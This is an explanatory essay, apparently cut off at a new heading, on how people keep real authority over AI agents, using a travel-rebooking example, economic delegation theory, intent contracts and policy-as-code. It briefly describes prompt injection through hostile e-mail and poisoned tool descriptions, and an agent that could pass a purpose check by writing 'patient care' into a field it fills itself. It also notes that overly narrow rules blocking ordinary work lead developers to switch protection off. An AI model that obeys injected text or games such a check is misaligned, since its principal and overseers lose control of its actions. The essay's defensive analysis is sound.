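# Specifying and verifying human authority over autonomous AI execution

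## How an AI agent acts, and what authority over it means

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out steps through software tools to complete a task. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent with the right tools can also buy the ticket. Companies and private users now let agents send mail, spend money, and change files and databases. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal.

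Law and policy generally expect people to stay in charge of AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI. But *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ideas of oversight behind such rules come from systems with identifiable points at which a person could step in. An agent may take hundreds of small steps between human checks. Economics and management theory are as relevant as computer science to the question of what a person must know and be able to do for the agent's actions to remain truly hers.

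For example, an assistant might rebook a business trip after a meeting has moved. It can read the traveller's mail and her company's travel policy, hold fares, buy tickets and send messages. The traveller is the principal, although her employer sets the travel rules and pays for the trip.

### The agent loop

The language model in an AI agent produces only text. A program called the harness supplies the model's context and executes its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run one operation with stated arguments, such as buying a particular fare for a particular passenger.

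*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools in a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. Control returns to the user only at that point, when the agent may already have made hundreds of tool calls.

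Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the same cycle and where a deployer can intervene. The model chooses which tools to call, but the deployer controls whether those calls run. She can approve some tools in advance, block others, and have the harness ask a person to approve the rest. She can also install hooks, small programs that can change or stop a call before it runs. She can cap the number of round trips or the amount spent on the agent's computing, but neither cap is on by default.

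These caps are blunt. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs failing software tests, and a cap of two round trips would stop it just before it edits a file. The same cap could let the travel assistant read an e-mail and buy a ticket. When a call is refused, the model receives the rejection as the call's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The table follows the rebooking through one pass of the loop.

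| Step | In the rebooking | What a person can do at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The traveller asks for a new itinerary | State what she wants and what the assistant must leave alone |
| Context | The harness assembles the request, the list of tools and any mail or policy text the assistant has read so far | Choose the sources it may read; look at what it has read |
| Model | The model returns text or asks for a tool call | Nothing directly, short of stopping the run |
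| Tool call | The model asks to buy a particular fare | Approve, change or block the call |
| Execution | The airline's system issues the ticket and charges the card | Very little |
| Result | The confirmation joins the context, and the cycle starts again or ends with a message to the traveller | Judge the outcome; undo whatever is still possible to undo |

The gap between the tool call and its execution matters most, because execution changes the state, meaning the data and conditions an action can alter. Here, those are bookings, card balances and other people's inboxes. The change is the action's effect, and it can differ from what the command suggests. For example, a call to cancel the outbound flight may, under some fare rules, also cancel the return. The loop can run without human controls at this point, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) names several practical ones, including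 a preview of the plan, confirmation of single steps, a means to pause or take over, and a preference for reversible forms of action such as drafts.

### Authority, oversight and control

Writers on AI governance often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on the management literature to distinguish them. Control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and people exercise it before or during the action. Oversight consists of watching, detecting and remedying, mostly after the fact or at the level of policy. The paper concludes that preventive oversight ultimately requires control. For example, an alarm for unusual spending can help prevent further spending only if someone can then freeze the card. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered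 AI* (Herrmann, 2025) likewise treats the power to review and the power to intervene as inseparable.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, under which a boss has authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, within a range the worker accepts. Authority is therefore about whose choice determines what happens, while control and oversight are ways to enforce that choice.

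Different people can hold control, oversight and authority. The company's IT department can shut the travel assistant down at any moment, which gives it control, but it has no say in where the traveller flies. An auditor who reads the logs a month later has oversight. The traveller has authority, but it has no effect if she cannot limit or stop the assistant. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), she would need to be able to inspect the evidence, reject or modify a plan, pause execution, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. The paper calls it "notification rather than control" if the agent asks her only after an irreversible act.

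The traveller may have all of these powers and still not know which purchases to refuse.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap between formal and real authority to unequal information.

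In the model, a principal and an agent (here an employee) face several possible projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither party would choose blindly. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α (above zero and at most one) measures how far his preferences agree with hers. Both can investigate the projects, but more effort reduces their own payoff. The principal learns the merits of all the projects with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

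Suppose that the principal keeps the formal right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not but the agent is, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since αB is better than nothing and a blind choice of her own would be worse. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her investigation

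The factor (1 − E)e is the probability that the agent in effect decides. If the principal is informed one time in five (E = 0.2) and the agent nine times in ten (e = 0.9), then (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72. The principal therefore approves the agent's choice in 72% of cases, even though she has the full formal right to refuse. She decides on her own knowledge in 20% of cases, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%.

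How much this reduces her payoff depends on α. Leaving out the effort of investigating, her payoff is about 0.85B if α is 0.9 and 0.56B if α is 0.5, although the agent decides equally often in both cases. A principal with a like-minded agent can therefore lose most of her real authority but little of her payoff, and she may not notice.

The principal also has good reason to let this happen. She decides how much to investigate by weighing the gain from being informed, (1 − αe)B, against the marginal cost. With α at 0.9, that gain is 0.55B if the agent is informed half the time, but only 0.19B if the agent is informed nine times in ten. The better-informed agent reduces the return on checking by about two thirds, so a sensible principal checks less. She also checks less when she has many subordinates, because it is harder to investigate each one. When time is short, she takes only a cursory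 look before accepting, as when a traveller has half an hour before a held fare lapses.

Aghion and Tirole note an important exception in a footnote. In their basic model, no serious project harms the principal. If one would leave her with a loss, and she can verify what the agent tells her, her power to approve or refuse regains some force even when she knows nothing herself. She can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. For example, a traveller might approve no fare until she has seen proof that it complies with company policy.

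Real authority is also hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often principals overrule their agents is misleading when agents hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. An unbroken run of approvals in a log is also ambiguous, since the principal may have checked every proposal from an excellent agent or approved them all without checking.

### From employees to AI agents

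Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to organisations that use AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that, unlike a human agent, an AI system has no significant cost of effort once developed and need not be averse to risk. The difficulty is giving it the correct objective, which requires someone to define the principal's aims and put them in digital form.

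Their model assigns roles differently from the travel example. The AI investigates on the principal's behalf, and the human is the agent, who may "fall asleep at the wheel" as the AI improves. The results therefore do not describe a traveller who supervises an assistant, but the assumptions about AI are still useful for deciding what applies to the travel example.

For an agent to decide in (1 − E)e of cases, it has to know more than the other party, and the other party has to prefer accepting its proposal to choosing blindly. Neither condition requires the agent to be human, so the information problem applies unchanged to AI agents.

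The argument about initiative applies less easily to AI agents. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an employee investigates less if he expects the principal to overrule him, so the principal may gain by leaving him alone. They conclude that a firm does best when its managers have somewhat too much to supervise, because overloaded managers can credibly promise not to interfere. If an AI agent has no effort costs, checking it takes attention and time but should not make it less diligent, so one of the main economic reasons for giving up formal authority no longer applies.

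The meaning of α also changes. For an employee, it reflects career, comfort and other private benefits. Baum and colleagues hold that the vocabulary of delegation transfers to AI agents, but they replace the assumption of separate interests, which the principal must align through incentives, with misalignment and behavioural drift. Aghion and Tirole also treat α as given, whereas an AI agent's α can shift in the middle of a task. This can happen through prompt injection, for instance, in which the agent wrongly treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. One hostile e-mail in the traveller's inbox could have this effect. A low rate of checking, sensible at an α of 0.9, would then become risky, and she would have no sign that anything had changed.

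Baum and colleagues describe a difference between human subordinates and AI agents that the economic model leaves out. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why something matters, and the subordinate will have learned much of the answer from training and from the workplace. They argue that neither asking nor this kind of learning is reliable with an AI agent, so the principal has to spell out beforehand what a human colleague would have picked up.

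One result of Athey and colleagues supports keeping the formal right to decide in human hands, because a person who holds it has more reason to study the options. In an example with their simplest cost function, the AI is informed 90% of the time and the human values the AI's choice half as much as her own. She learns the merits of the options 55% of the time if the final decision is hers, and 10% of the time if it is the AI's.

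### Four conditions

If information largely determines who has real authority, what does a principal need before an agent's action counts as her own decision? The argument for four conditions follows.

The user must have stated her aim in a form that she or a program can check an action against. Otherwise, whatever trip the assistant's model selects counts as the right one, and she has no standard for judging it wrong.

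She must be able to see the inputs the agent acts on. A proposal to fly a day early looks the same whether it rests on the client's latest message, an outdated one or a planted one. But an agent's inputs are not always visible. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the record with a shorter one. The user cannot read one part of the new record, an encrypted item which, Bolin explains, preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation.

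To have authority over an agent, a person must know its delegation envelope, the set of actions it may take without asking again. Otherwise, she has not decided which actions the envelope includes. Something other than the agent's own compliance must also enforce these limits, because otherwise the agent has the final say.

Lastly, she must be able to foresee the effects of what she approves. If she approves a command to cancel one flight and cannot foresee that she will also lose the return flight, she has not approved that loss.

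A principal who lacks any of these for an action that matters has formal authority over it but little real authority, though not every action requires all four in full. In the terms of the 1997 model, visible inputs and foresight raise E, the principal's chance of being informed. A stated aim and firm limits mainly raise α, the degree of congruence, and Aghion and Tirole mention rules that restrict a subordinate's possible actions as a way to improve it. Because the conditions act on two quantities, more of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, a traveller whose assistant can buy only refundable fares below a fixed price needs to know much less about each fare.

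*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, gives some idea of what users ask for. When considering permission, the practitioners cared not only whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Matching what they wanted is the condition of a stated aim. The other two concerns apply after the action, and they point to an objection.

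### Ruling by results

A principal might reply that she needs very little of this. She can tell the assistant to get her to the meeting, check what it did, and reverse it if it is wrong.

Management theory has long recommended something similar. In Baum and colleagues' summary, Peter Drucker's manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the work and assesses the performance afterwards. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a software version for agents that operate applications through their screens. People would specify the properties that must hold once the agent has finished, and would let the agent choose the steps. Approving individual steps wrongly reassures people, because a step can run without error and still miss the intended outcome or damage neighbouring records.

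Aghion and Tirole analyse the economics of contingent delegation, in which the agent needs no prior approval but the principal can still stop or reverse a project at some cost. She will do so only if the loss from letting it stand exceeds that cost. For example, if cancelling a ticket costs $150, she will keep one that is $80 more expensive than the best fare but cancel one to the wrong city.

The objection is right that a person can have authority over a trip without following the assistant's search through forty fares. It is also right about the many actions whose errors somebody will notice and can easily reverse; Manheim and Homewood cite banks that discover a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. But they also insist that oversight after the fact requires detecting the failure and being able to reverse or at least repair it. Many actions don't meet both conditions. For example, a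 message telling a client that the traveller is not coming stays in the client's inbox. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint placed after payment or delivery records consent too late.

A principal also cannot assume that a system has a way to reverse an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly described how the agent's tools work and 37 clearly described activity traces, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints sit and only 2 clearly described recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail and could see only what developers had published, so the figures don't estimate how many systems lack recovery. They do suggest that a deployer who wants to control an agent by reversing its actions will often have trouble finding out whether she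 can.

Ruling by results also requires a stated aim and some foresight, two of the conditions it seems to make unnecessary. The principal cannot judge an outcome without a stated aim, and *Task-State Governance* has her write one down as a formal contract before the agent starts. She needs foresight because, to leave an action to later correction, she must know in advance that correction will be possible.

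### Delegating in order not to know

The other general objection is that people delegate work so that they no longer have to know about it, and a principal who must understand every action might as well do the work herself.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviewed each item, the arrangement would become a series of single approvals and lose its efficiency gain. Such reviews may also be poor, and there is considerable experimental evidence on this. Herrmann goes further and argues that if users routinely have to intervene, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the AI.

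This objection is sound against any version of the four conditions that requires the principal to attend to every action as it happens, but it has less force if she can meet the conditions in advance for whole classes of action. Baum and colleagues propose that she specify the purposes of the delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, what it should consider when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must come back to her. She then gains the knowledge she needs earlier and with less effort. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who rubber-stamps decisions from one who voluntarily leaves minor matters to others. A traveller who lets the assistant choose her seat has decided to delegate that choice, but if she approves a fare change she has not understood, the assistant has made the decision for her.

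Rules for whole classes can fail to prevent a bad pattern across decisions that are each reasonable. In the correspondence example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, but after a week the refusals have fallen disproportionately on students who asked for supervision. Approving each refusal individually would probably not have caught this either. The principal has to look at the pattern afterwards and revise her instructions.

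The amount of live attention still needed depends on the action. Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate it before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, at points of high uncertainty, and wherever the action affects people other than the one who delegated it. In the rebooking, the traveller would therefore need to pay attention when the assistant buys the ticket and messages the client. The assistant can read the policy, compare fares and place a free hold while the traveller does something else.

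## Specifying what the agent is to achieve

A principal who wants to decide in advance which actions need her attention must first state her intent. Her intent is what she wants to be true when the work is finished and what she allows the agent to do to get there. An instruction is the wording she uses, such as "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting", and one instruction can fit several intents. A plan is a sequence of steps, and many plans can serve the same intent. A preference ranks outcomes but does not authorize actions. For example, a traveller's liking for aisle seats and dislike of early flights do not permit anyone to spend her employer's money.

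Developers train AI models on human preferences. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a workshop position paper, Haryanto argues that such training gives a model tendencies but cannot show that anyone authorised a particular action. Haryanto defines an intent as a mandate that an accountable person or institution writes and that the agent cannot create, change or revoke. The mandate is a structured record, called an intent object, that contains a purpose in plain language, constraints that a program can check, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date, and the name of a person who decides whatever falls outside its scope.

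### Four contracts

In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), Armesto and Kolb propose a more detailed intent object. They call producing it "intent compilation", by analogy with compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run.

Armesto and Kolb start from the difference between closed and open tasks. In a board game, the rules settle in advance which moves are legal and what counts as winning, so a system that searches longer tends to play better. In an office, much of this is unsettled when the request arrives. "Notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking someone to approve it. They therefore describe an action by six components: the operation, its object, the content, who is acting, the tool and the time. The same text may be allowed as a draft but forbidden as a sent message.

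Armesto and Kolb's intent object has four parts, which they call contracts. A contract is a set of conditions on the agent's actions, not a legal agreement. Their example is a travel rebooking, and the table gives its terms in full.

| Contract | What it settles | Terms for the rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What exactly the principal is asking for | Identify the traveller, booking, destination, meeting time, cabin and arrival deadline. Arrive before the meeting starts. Keep the same cabin unless someone approves a change. Ask if the meeting time is missing. |
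| Evidentiary | Which information the agent may rely on | Use the current booking record, the current travel policy, the approved employee profile, and airline availability less than 15 minutes old. Reject outdated policy documents. Policy overrides preference. |
| Procedural | How the agent may proceed | Retrieve the booking, check the policy, search for alternatives, compare fares, hold a fare if the limits allow it, and draft a notification. Release the hold if a request for approval fails. |
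| Institutional | On whose authority the agent acts | Act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is unchanged and the new fare is at most $200 higher. Seek approval for international travel, a visa risk, a policy exception or a larger increase. Keep logs for 365 days. |

Under these terms the assistant may hold a fare and draft a message to the client without asking, but it may not buy the ticket on its own. It should ask about an increase close to the $200 limit.

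Writing the terms out also exposes gaps in the one-sentence request. Suppose the only suitable domestic flight has seats left in a higher cabin for $50 more. The agent may not book one on its own, because the cabin is different, but none of the institutional contract's conditions for seeking approval are met. The agent has to ask a person only because the semantic contract requires the same cabin "unless approved".

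### Closure gaps

Armesto and Kolb call whatever remains unsettled in a contract its closure gap. For each contract i, they define the gap as:

Cᵢ = 1 − Pr(contract i is specific enough for this kind of action, given what is known so far)

If the client's e-mail gives the new day of the meeting but no hour, the assistant might have a 60% chance of knowing enough to choose a flight, which would make the semantic gap 0.4. The gap can also be measured as the expected cost of closing it, which here is that of asking the traveller one question.

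The gaps help determine what the agent should do next. It should ask a question to resolve a semantic gap. It can close an evidentiary gap by retrieving a newer document or reconciling two that conflict. It can close a procedural gap by simulating the action or switching to an approved tool. An institutional gap requires someone's approval. Searching more fares helps only when all four contracts are settled and the best itinerary found so far is still poor. The agent may act with larger gaps when the stakes are lower, so it can make a reversible formatting change with more left unresolved than it could for a medical recommendation.

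Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Armesto and Kolb suggest estimating them from signs such as repeated clarification questions, conflicting citations and refused permissions. They acknowledge that these estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed.

The scheme separates two failures that a simple success score would combine. An assistant that picks a bad flight under clear terms has searched badly. If it finds an excellent flight but relies on last year's travel policy, Armesto and Kolb call the failure misclosure, because nobody can properly approve the itinerary even if it is good. They hypothesise that on tasks with large closure gaps, closing the largest one will lead to an authorised action more efficiently than adding computing time, and they outline a benchmark that would test this by altering one contract at a time.

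The paper proposes a conceptual framework and reports no deployed system or new experiments. Both authors are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they mention as illustrations. The four contracts are best taken as a checklist whose value nobody has yet measured.

### The delegation envelope

The contracts together determine the delegation envelope. If K stands for the four contracts and A for all the actions available to the agent, Armesto and Kolb define the envelope as:

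D(K) = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The four conditions require the action a to satisfy the semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι) contracts. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that fails any one condition is outside the envelope. For example, the assistant may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin for $120 more if it found the fare in availability data that are five minutes old, but not if the data are 40 minutes old.

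A program can often only estimate whether a condition holds, for instance because it has to interpret a policy written in prose. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a second version, in which an action is inside the envelope if the probability that all four conditions hold reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the severity of the action. If each condition has a 98% probability of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all four hold is about 92%. That would be enough for a free hold with a threshold of 90%, but not for a purchase with a threshold of 99%.

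The first of Armesto and Kolb's two propositions about envelopes is that strengthening the conditions cannot enlarge the envelope. If every new condition implies the one it replaces, then D(K′) ⊆ D(K), where K′ stands for the revised contracts. This is because an action that passes the new conditions must also pass the old ones, so it was already in the envelope.

Suppose the employer lowers the limit on fare increases from $200 to $150, and the assistant has found three otherwise acceptable fares that cost $120, $180 and $240 more than the original. Before the change, it could hold the $120 and $180 options. Afterwards, it can hold only the $120 option. A principal can thus tighten an agent's limits in a hurry without accidentally authorising something that was previously forbidden.

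This guarantee has conditions. Replacing "same cabin" with "cheapest cabin" admits some fares that the old rule excluded, even though it may sound stricter. The proposition also assumes a fixed set of available actions, so the envelope may grow if the employer gives the assistant a hotel-booking tool. It may also grow if she splits a forbidden action called "rebook" into a hold and a purchase, because the hold on its own may be allowed.

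The second proposition is that steps which are each allowed may be forbidden together. For a sequence of k actions, the envelope is:

D* = {(a₁, …, aₖ) : every aⱼ ∈ Dⱼ, and G(a₁, …, aₖ)}

Dⱼ is the envelope at step j. G is a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of the steps, the separation of duties, accumulated risk, and whether later steps make earlier ones harder to reverse. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft a payment instruction and approve payments, but forbids anyone to do both in one workflow. Each step passes its own check, so enforcing this restriction requires a rule that covers both steps together.

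The rebooking has the same weakness. If the client moves the meeting twice and each new flight costs $150 more than the last, each change is below the $200 limit, but the trip costs $300 more in total. The intent object in the table has no rule on the total increase.

A supervisor can also widen what is allowed by approving a whole workflow that includes steps the agent could not take outside it. This is consistent with the formula because an early approval can enlarge the envelope at a later step.

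### Describing the steps or the result

An intent object can describe the steps the agent should take or the state that should result. *Task-State Governance* calls these plan intent and state intent, and gives the example of a project briefing postponed by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight booking that is already settled must stay the same. A list of steps can specify the two changes, but not the requirement to leave the booking unchanged.

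The paper replaces the list of steps with three descriptions of state. The desired state holds the values that the user authorises the agent to bring about. The preservation scope holds the facts it must leave alone, and the observed state is what the applications currently display. A task is complete only if:

(observed ⊨ desired) ∧ (observed ⊨ preserved)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In the rebooking, the desired state would be a confirmed seat on a flight that arrives before the meeting, and the preservation scope would include the return flight and the hotel. A run that secures the right outbound seat but loses the return flight therefore fails.

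The researchers built a prototype, TaskVM, that shows the three descriptions side by side and turns the user's edits into clicks and typing in ordinary applications. A separate AI verifier then examines new screenshots instead of relying on the agent's report of success. It looks for visible evidence that the agent made the change, so that a state that already existed is not counted as the agent's work. The verifier can protect only what the user has listed and the screen displays, so a traveller who forgets to list her hotel booking will get no warning if it disappears.

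On 36 automated task instances, TaskVM satisfied more of the contracts' obligations than agents that followed procedures, but it used more computation. In a controlled study, 37 participants used both TaskVM and a conversational interface. Both replayed prepared executions, so the outcomes were the same. Participants felt significantly more able to recover from errors with TaskVM, and trusted it more. Fourteen of them later tried TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks and used its recovery functions.

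The controlled study fixed the outcomes, so it isolates the interface's effect on how people felt. It cannot show that they made better decisions, and greater trust is an advantage only if the agent is trustworthy. The automated test is more relevant to authority, although it scored agents on the kind of obligation that TaskVM was designed to meet.

State intent specifies most of what Armesto and Kolb's semantic contract covers, but it does not replace the other three parts. They mention a software patch that passes its tests but fails review because it was made with an unlogged set of tools, so nobody can audit how it was made. Likewise, a ticket can match the itinerary the traveller wanted but be charged to another department's card. An organisation that cares about such things has to specify method and authority in the intent object as well as results.

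### From written policy to formal rules

Most organisations already have rules in ordinary prose, and few travellers would write out four contracts for each trip. A language model could translate the prose into formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and written policy documents into Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for rules that permit or forbid actions. In Cedar, the rebooking limit would become a rule that forbids a fare hold when the increase exceeds $200.

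The process has four steps:

1. A program derives a schema from the tool descriptions. The schema lists the actions and data that a rule may refer to.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro in the experiments, reads the policy and writes candidate rules.
3. Conventional software checks the rules for errors in syntax, references to things outside the schema, rules that have no effect, and rules that contradict one another. If it finds a fault, the model tries again, up to three times.
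4. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, and its comments also go back to the rule-writing model.

The conventional software in the third step gives definite answers, but only about the form and consistency of the rules. The fourth step relies on a language model's judgment of whether each rule means what the policy means. A set of rules can therefore pass every formal check and still mistranslate the policy.

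Mondl and colleagues tested the system on a written policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had translated 23 of the rules into program checks by hand, and Mondl and colleagues report that their automatic translation covers more. They replayed recorded agent runs through the Cedar rules and counted the runs in which at least one rule blocked an action. The rules blocked an action in 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, depending on the test condition.

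That figure shows that the rules fire, but gives little indication of whether they distinguish harmful writes from useful ones. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, forbid any write until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. Many of the recorded runs were ordinary tasks without an attack, and in a replay the agent cannot stop to obtain the confirmation. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage and did not test whether an agent could still do its job. They also warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch off the protection altogether.

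The comparison with the hand-written checks is also uneven, because only 15 of the 29 restrictions that fired in the replays came from the written policy. The other 14 reproduce checks in the earlier team's software. The policy text does not contain these checks, so Mondl and colleagues had a third model, Claude Opus 4.7, transcribe them separately.

The published Cedar translation has no rules for four of the policy's eight sections, which cover how the agent presents itself, frames clinical reasoning, talks the user through its work, and refuses misuse. Cedar can block tool calls but not what the agent says in conversation. It also keeps no memory between requests, so other software has to check whether the user has confirmed a write and pass the result to Cedar.

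Some requirements can be translated only roughly. A requirement to keep queries narrow became a ban on requesting more than 50 results. Another rule allows the agent to use patient data only for care. It is enforced by checking that the "purpose" field in the tool call contains the words "patient care", but the agent fills in that field itself, so an agent with another purpose could pass by entering those words. An employer who translates a travel policy this way can expect to keep the $200 limit exactly, but a request to "choose a reasonable connection" will become a number that a person or model made up.

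### Requests that leave something out

Translation depends on the policy or request containing what the agent needs. If information is missing, the agent can guess or ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) summarises experiments in which incomplete requests reduce agents' performance and letting them ask questions recovers part of the loss.

One of these experiments, *LHAW* (2026), removed information from complete descriptions of long tasks to create 285 incomplete variants, and gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. Models differed widely in how they used it. The simulated user can consult the original description, so the missing information always exists, but a real traveller may not have decided yet whether she would accept a connection through Denver.

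Agents can learn to judge better when to ask a question. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to do this and tested it on a set of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague ones. Across the whole set, it was right about whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time. *CLEAT* reports both figures because an agent that asked about every instruction would score perfectly on the vague ones.

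Asking more questions does not necessarily improve an agent's performance. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined underspecified software tasks in which the agent could ask a simulated user one round of questions before starting work. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, partly because the answers added irrelevant or unusable material to the agent's context. The researchers trained a model to ask only relevant questions that a user could be expected to answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, but agents still failed at most of the tasks.

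The result most directly relevant to authority comes from *AM-Bench* (2026), which distinguishes missing or ambiguous goals from missing or ambiguous constraints. It estimates that when the goal is underspecified, giving agents the information they ask for would raise the task completion rate by 15.4 percentage points and the success rate by 15.3. Constraint violations would decrease little. The estimates apply to particular models and tasks, but they suggest that clarifying questions work better for finding out where the traveller wants to go than for keeping the assistant below her fare limit. It is safer to write the limits into the intent object before the agent starts.

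### When the intent object is wrong

Even a complete intent object can misstate what the principal wants. Armesto and Kolb's rebooking example requires "arrival before meeting_start_time". A flight that lands ten minutes before the meeting meets this criterion, and the assistant may hold it without asking if it is cheap, domestic and in the same cabin. The traveller would miss the start of her meeting even though the assistant complied with every term.

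Armesto and Kolb argue that an intent object is valuable mainly because it makes unresolved questions visible. It does this when a field is blank, but a field with the wrong content looks settled. The closure gap doesn't detect such errors, because it measures whether a contract is specific enough, and an incorrect contract can be as specific as a correct one.

Haryanto proposes a second check to catch actions that satisfy the formal constraints but are still harmful. A program first tests the constraints, such as a requirement that a company have at least six months of cash left before an agent recommends new spending. A separate language model then compares the proposed action with the mandate's stated purpose and guidance. It can block an action that the program allowed but cannot override the program's rejections. Such a model might well flag that a ten-minute margin defeats the purpose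 of attending a meeting, but only if the mandate mentions that purpose. Haryanto has not yet tested this arrangement.

Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that a check at the moment of execution cannot settle the matter. The system it describes, also called Faramesh, permits, defers or denies each action an agent proposes. It first converts the proposal into a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same operation look identical. It then decides based on the standardised action A, the policy P and the current state of the system S. Fatmi uses "intent" to mean the agent's proposal, whereas Armesto and Kolb use it to mean the principal's aim.

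Converting a proposal into standard form discards the agent's reasoning and any explanation it gave. Two proposals with different purposes can therefore produce the same A. For example, the assistant might propose the same fare hold because the client really moved the meeting, or because a planted e-mail falsely said so. If P and S are also the same, any fixed rule that uses only A, P and S must give both proposals the same answer. If one proposal is right and the other wrong, that answer is wrong for one of them. Fatmi calls the correctness of intent "undecidable" at this point.

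The word suggests a limit on what any computer could work out, but the argument is about missing information. It depends on several assumptions:

- The standard form must omit whatever distinguishes the right proposal from the wrong one.
- The policy and the recorded state must not contain that information either.
- The check must be deterministic, and the trusted part of the system must not interpret meaning.

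Fatmi adopts these restrictions so that an auditor can later repeat every decision and get the same result. A designer who relaxes them can catch some of the errors. For example, if the standard form of an e-mail includes the number of recipients, the check can distinguish a routine notification from a bulk mailing. If the recorded state includes the time of the meeting and the travel time from the airport, a rule can reject the flight that lands ten minutes before the meeting. The argument therefore does not show that comparing actions with an intent object is futile.

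An intent object may not fully capture the principal's aim. Two travellers could submit identical objects even though one wants to be in the meeting room when the meeting starts and the other only has to join by phone from the airport. A program given only the object and the proposed flight must treat them alike, so if the flight lands in time for the call but too late to reach the room, it will be wrong about one of them. Adding detail to the object helps only with differences that somebody thought to write down.

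Faramesh can bring in new information by deferring an action until a person responds. It then adds the response to the state and evaluates the action again. But it defers an action only when a rule calls for it, and the rebooking terms don't require the assistant to ask before it places a hold on a cheap domestic flight in the same cabin.

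## Inspecting what the agent acts on

An intent object can list the sources the travel assistant should rely on, but it does not show which ones the assistant used. The traveller can start by looking at what the assistant read, but much of that never appears on her screen.

### Six kinds of input

The harness builds the model's context from material by many authors. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* calls such input "mixed-trust" because the user's intent, harmless page content, deceptive prompts and tampered tool output can all arrive in one stream. The table lists the main inputs to the rebooking. The last column describes a common arrangement, but products differ.

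| Input | In the rebooking | Who can write it | What the traveller can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's words | Her request and later corrections | The traveller | All of it |
| Operator's instructions | Standing instructions from the employer that deploys the assistant | The employer and its software supplier | Little or nothing |
| Retrieved documents | The client's e-mail, the travel policy | Anyone who can send her mail or edit the page | The original, if she knows which one the assistant opened |
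| Tool descriptions | Text explaining what the fare-hold tool does | The tool's supplier | Often only the tool's name |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier trips | The assistant, drawing on earlier sessions | Sometimes a list of notes, rarely where each came from |
| Earlier results | Fare lists, confirmations, replies from other agents | The airline's system and other services | A status line or a summary |

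A model reads a tool's description before calling the tool, but few users would think to check it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested agents on 150 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions in tool descriptions. Without a defence, 38.1% of the attacks succeeded against an agent running on Qwen3-max.

Memory can be just as hard to inspect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a personal agent that can serve several people through different messaging channels. Each person has a separate transcript, but all sessions share one memory, which goes into every call to the model. A user could read her whole transcript and still miss something that reached the model from another person's session.

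### Access, origin and influence

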